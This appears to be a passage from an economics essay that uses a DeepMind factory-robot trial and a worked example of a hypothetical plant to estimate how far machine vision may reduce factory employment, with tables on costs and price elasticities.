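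DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A second DeepMind model kept track of the overall job. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

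Picking loose parts from a bin is harder than picking up a part that always arrives in the same position, because loose parts overlap and lie at different angles. It also differs from the welding and painting that carmakers automated long ago. If general models can do it without new programming for each part, machine vision could affect people who move and sort materials as well as inspectors.

Whether 96 per cent is good enough depends on what counts as one success. If it means one bracket, and each container holds ten, only about two thirds of containers would be completely right (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If it means a whole container, the robots are much closer to practical use. A robot that detects its mistakes and signals for help is far more useful than one that sends the wrong bracket down the line. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind has not published the number of attempts, how long each took or the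 speed of the line, so the robots' cost cannot be compared with that of a worker. The trial, a proof of concept, is good evidence that general models can do useful factory work, but not yet that they can do it more cheaply than people.

### A plant with 100 workers

A hypothetical plant illustrates what the forecast requires. It has 100 workers, seven of whom only inspect parts. It installs a camera system, dismisses the seven inspectors and hires one technician at the same pay as an inspector. The other 93 workers carry on as before, and the plant's output doesn't change.

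| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 7 | 0 |
| Technicians | 0 | 1 |
| Other workers | 93 | 93 |
| **All workers** | **100** | **94** |
| Labour cost | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Camera system | 0 | 0.8 |
| Materials and other costs | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| **Total cost** | **100** | **97.0** |

Labour was 30 per cent of the plant's costs, so employing 6 per cent fewer people cuts total costs by 1.8 per cent. The vision system adds 0.8 per cent. Because it catches faults earlier, the plant throws away less material, which saves another 2 per cent. The net saving is 3 per cent of costs, two thirds of it from less scrap.

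To employ 100 people again, the plant must sell 6.4 per cent more (100 ÷ 94 = 1.064). If it passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 3 per cent, so the price elasticity of demand must be about 2.1 (6.4 ÷ 3). If it keeps half of the saving as profit, its prices fall by 1.5 per cent and the elasticity must be about 4.3.

The result depends on the price of the system. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the plant's total costs are about $23 million, and 0.8 per cent of that is $187,000. The bare-bones system of 2024, spread over five years, would cost less, about $159,000 a year. The full system would cost about $631,000 a year, or 2.7 per cent of the plant's costs. Total costs would then fall by only 1.1 per cent, and bringing employment back to 100 would take an elasticity of nearly 6. Both systems remove six jobs at first, but the cheaper one gives the plant a much better chance of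 restoring them through lower prices.

The example favours the forecast in one respect. In Svanberg and colleagues' data, visual tasks make up between 2 and 30 per cent of the work in any occupation that has them. If inspectors spend 30 per cent of the day looking at parts, a plant would need more than 20 of them before cameras saved seven people's work. But the example also understates the possible job losses. A plant with less scrap can make fewer parts and still ship the same number, so it may need fewer machine operators as well, and its suppliers sell less material.

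### One firm and the whole sector

An elasticity of 2.1 is plausible for a single company, because a lower price can draw customers from competitors. It is much less plausible for manufacturing as a whole, where demand for goods rises only modestly when their prices fall. The table applies a 3 per cent price cut to the plant with 94 workers.

| Who installs the system | Price elasticity | Change in sales | Workers (100 before) |
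|---|---|---|---|
| One company with close competitors | 4 | +12% | 105 |
| Break-even case | 2.1 | +6.4% | 100 |
| Every maker of a product | 1 | +3% | 97 |
| Every factory | 0.6 | +1.8% | 96 |

As with robots, the first company gains mostly at the expense of its rivals. If the rivals need one worker for each 1 per cent of the first company's original output, they could shed up to 12 jobs between them. Once they install the same system, the first company loses its price advantage, and employment in the industry moves towards the figures in the lower rows.

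The elasticity of 0.6 in the last row is Boppart's estimate for American spending on goods relative to services, so it is only a rough guide to how much more people would buy from factories. The response may be weaker for mature products. Bessen's recent estimates for cloth, steel and cars were all below 0.2, which would leave the plant with 94 or 95 workers.

American factories could avoid much of the loss if they adopted machine vision before their foreign competitors, because some of their extra sales would replace imports. But that advantage is unlikely to last long, since suppliers sell these systems all over the world and DeepMind chose plants in Hungary and Germany for its trial.

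The forecast is right about the direction of change across the sector if machine vision mostly replaces inspectors in factories that already have enough of them. However, a loss of 4 per cent of factory jobs would be a high estimate for inspection alone, because the country has fewer than five inspectors for every 100 factory workers, compared with seven in the hypothetical plant, and many inspectors also do work that a camera cannot. If the loss took ten years, manufacturers could probably achieve it by leaving vacancies unfilled.

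### Shortages, returning production and new inspection

The figure of 94 workers assumes that the plant had 100 and could have kept them, but it might have been unable to hire enough inspectors. If two of the seven posts were vacant, the plant had 98 workers before it bought the cameras, and it needs only 4.3 per cent more sales to employ that many again. It may already have been turning down orders worth that much because it could not inspect the parts in time. If all seven inspectors had retired and nobody had applied to replace them, the new technician would be a net gain of one job. Benmelech and Zator found that German firms often buy robots because they struggle to hire workers, so a count of the tasks that machines take over will exaggerate the number of people they put out of work.

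Machine vision could also affect where a company makes its products. If a part costs $100 to import and $102 to make in the United States, a saving of 3 per cent would lower the American cost to about $99, which could lead the company to open an American plant with 94 workers. A similar plant without cameras would employ 100, but without the cameras the company would have gone on importing, so the country gains 94 factory jobs. Few products are likely to be so close to the margin. In most of the offshoring case studies that Houseman and her colleagues collected, the reported saving on Chinese goods was 30 to 50 per cent, so a 3 per cent reduction in American costs would make little difference.

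In the third case, the cameras do inspection that nobody did before. Many factories check only a sample of their products by hand, because checking every one would cost too much. If the plant had no full-time inspectors and used cameras to examine every part, the system would still cost 0.8 per cent of the plant's total costs and a technician would add 0.3 per cent, but the plant would save 2 per cent on scrap. Costs would fall by 0.9 per cent and employment would rise from 100 to 101, even with no extra sales. Output per worker would fall slightly, so productivity statistics based on gross output would show a small decline even though the investment had cut costs.

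Factories may commonly use machine vision for checks that people never did. Svanberg and colleagues cite research on AI start-ups in which 98 per cent said their products improved what customers could do, while only half said their products reduced labour costs. Start-ups have an obvious reason to describe their products that way, and a tool that helps inspectors may later replace some of them. But if this use is common, the number of cameras in factories will be a poor guide to the number of jobs they remove.
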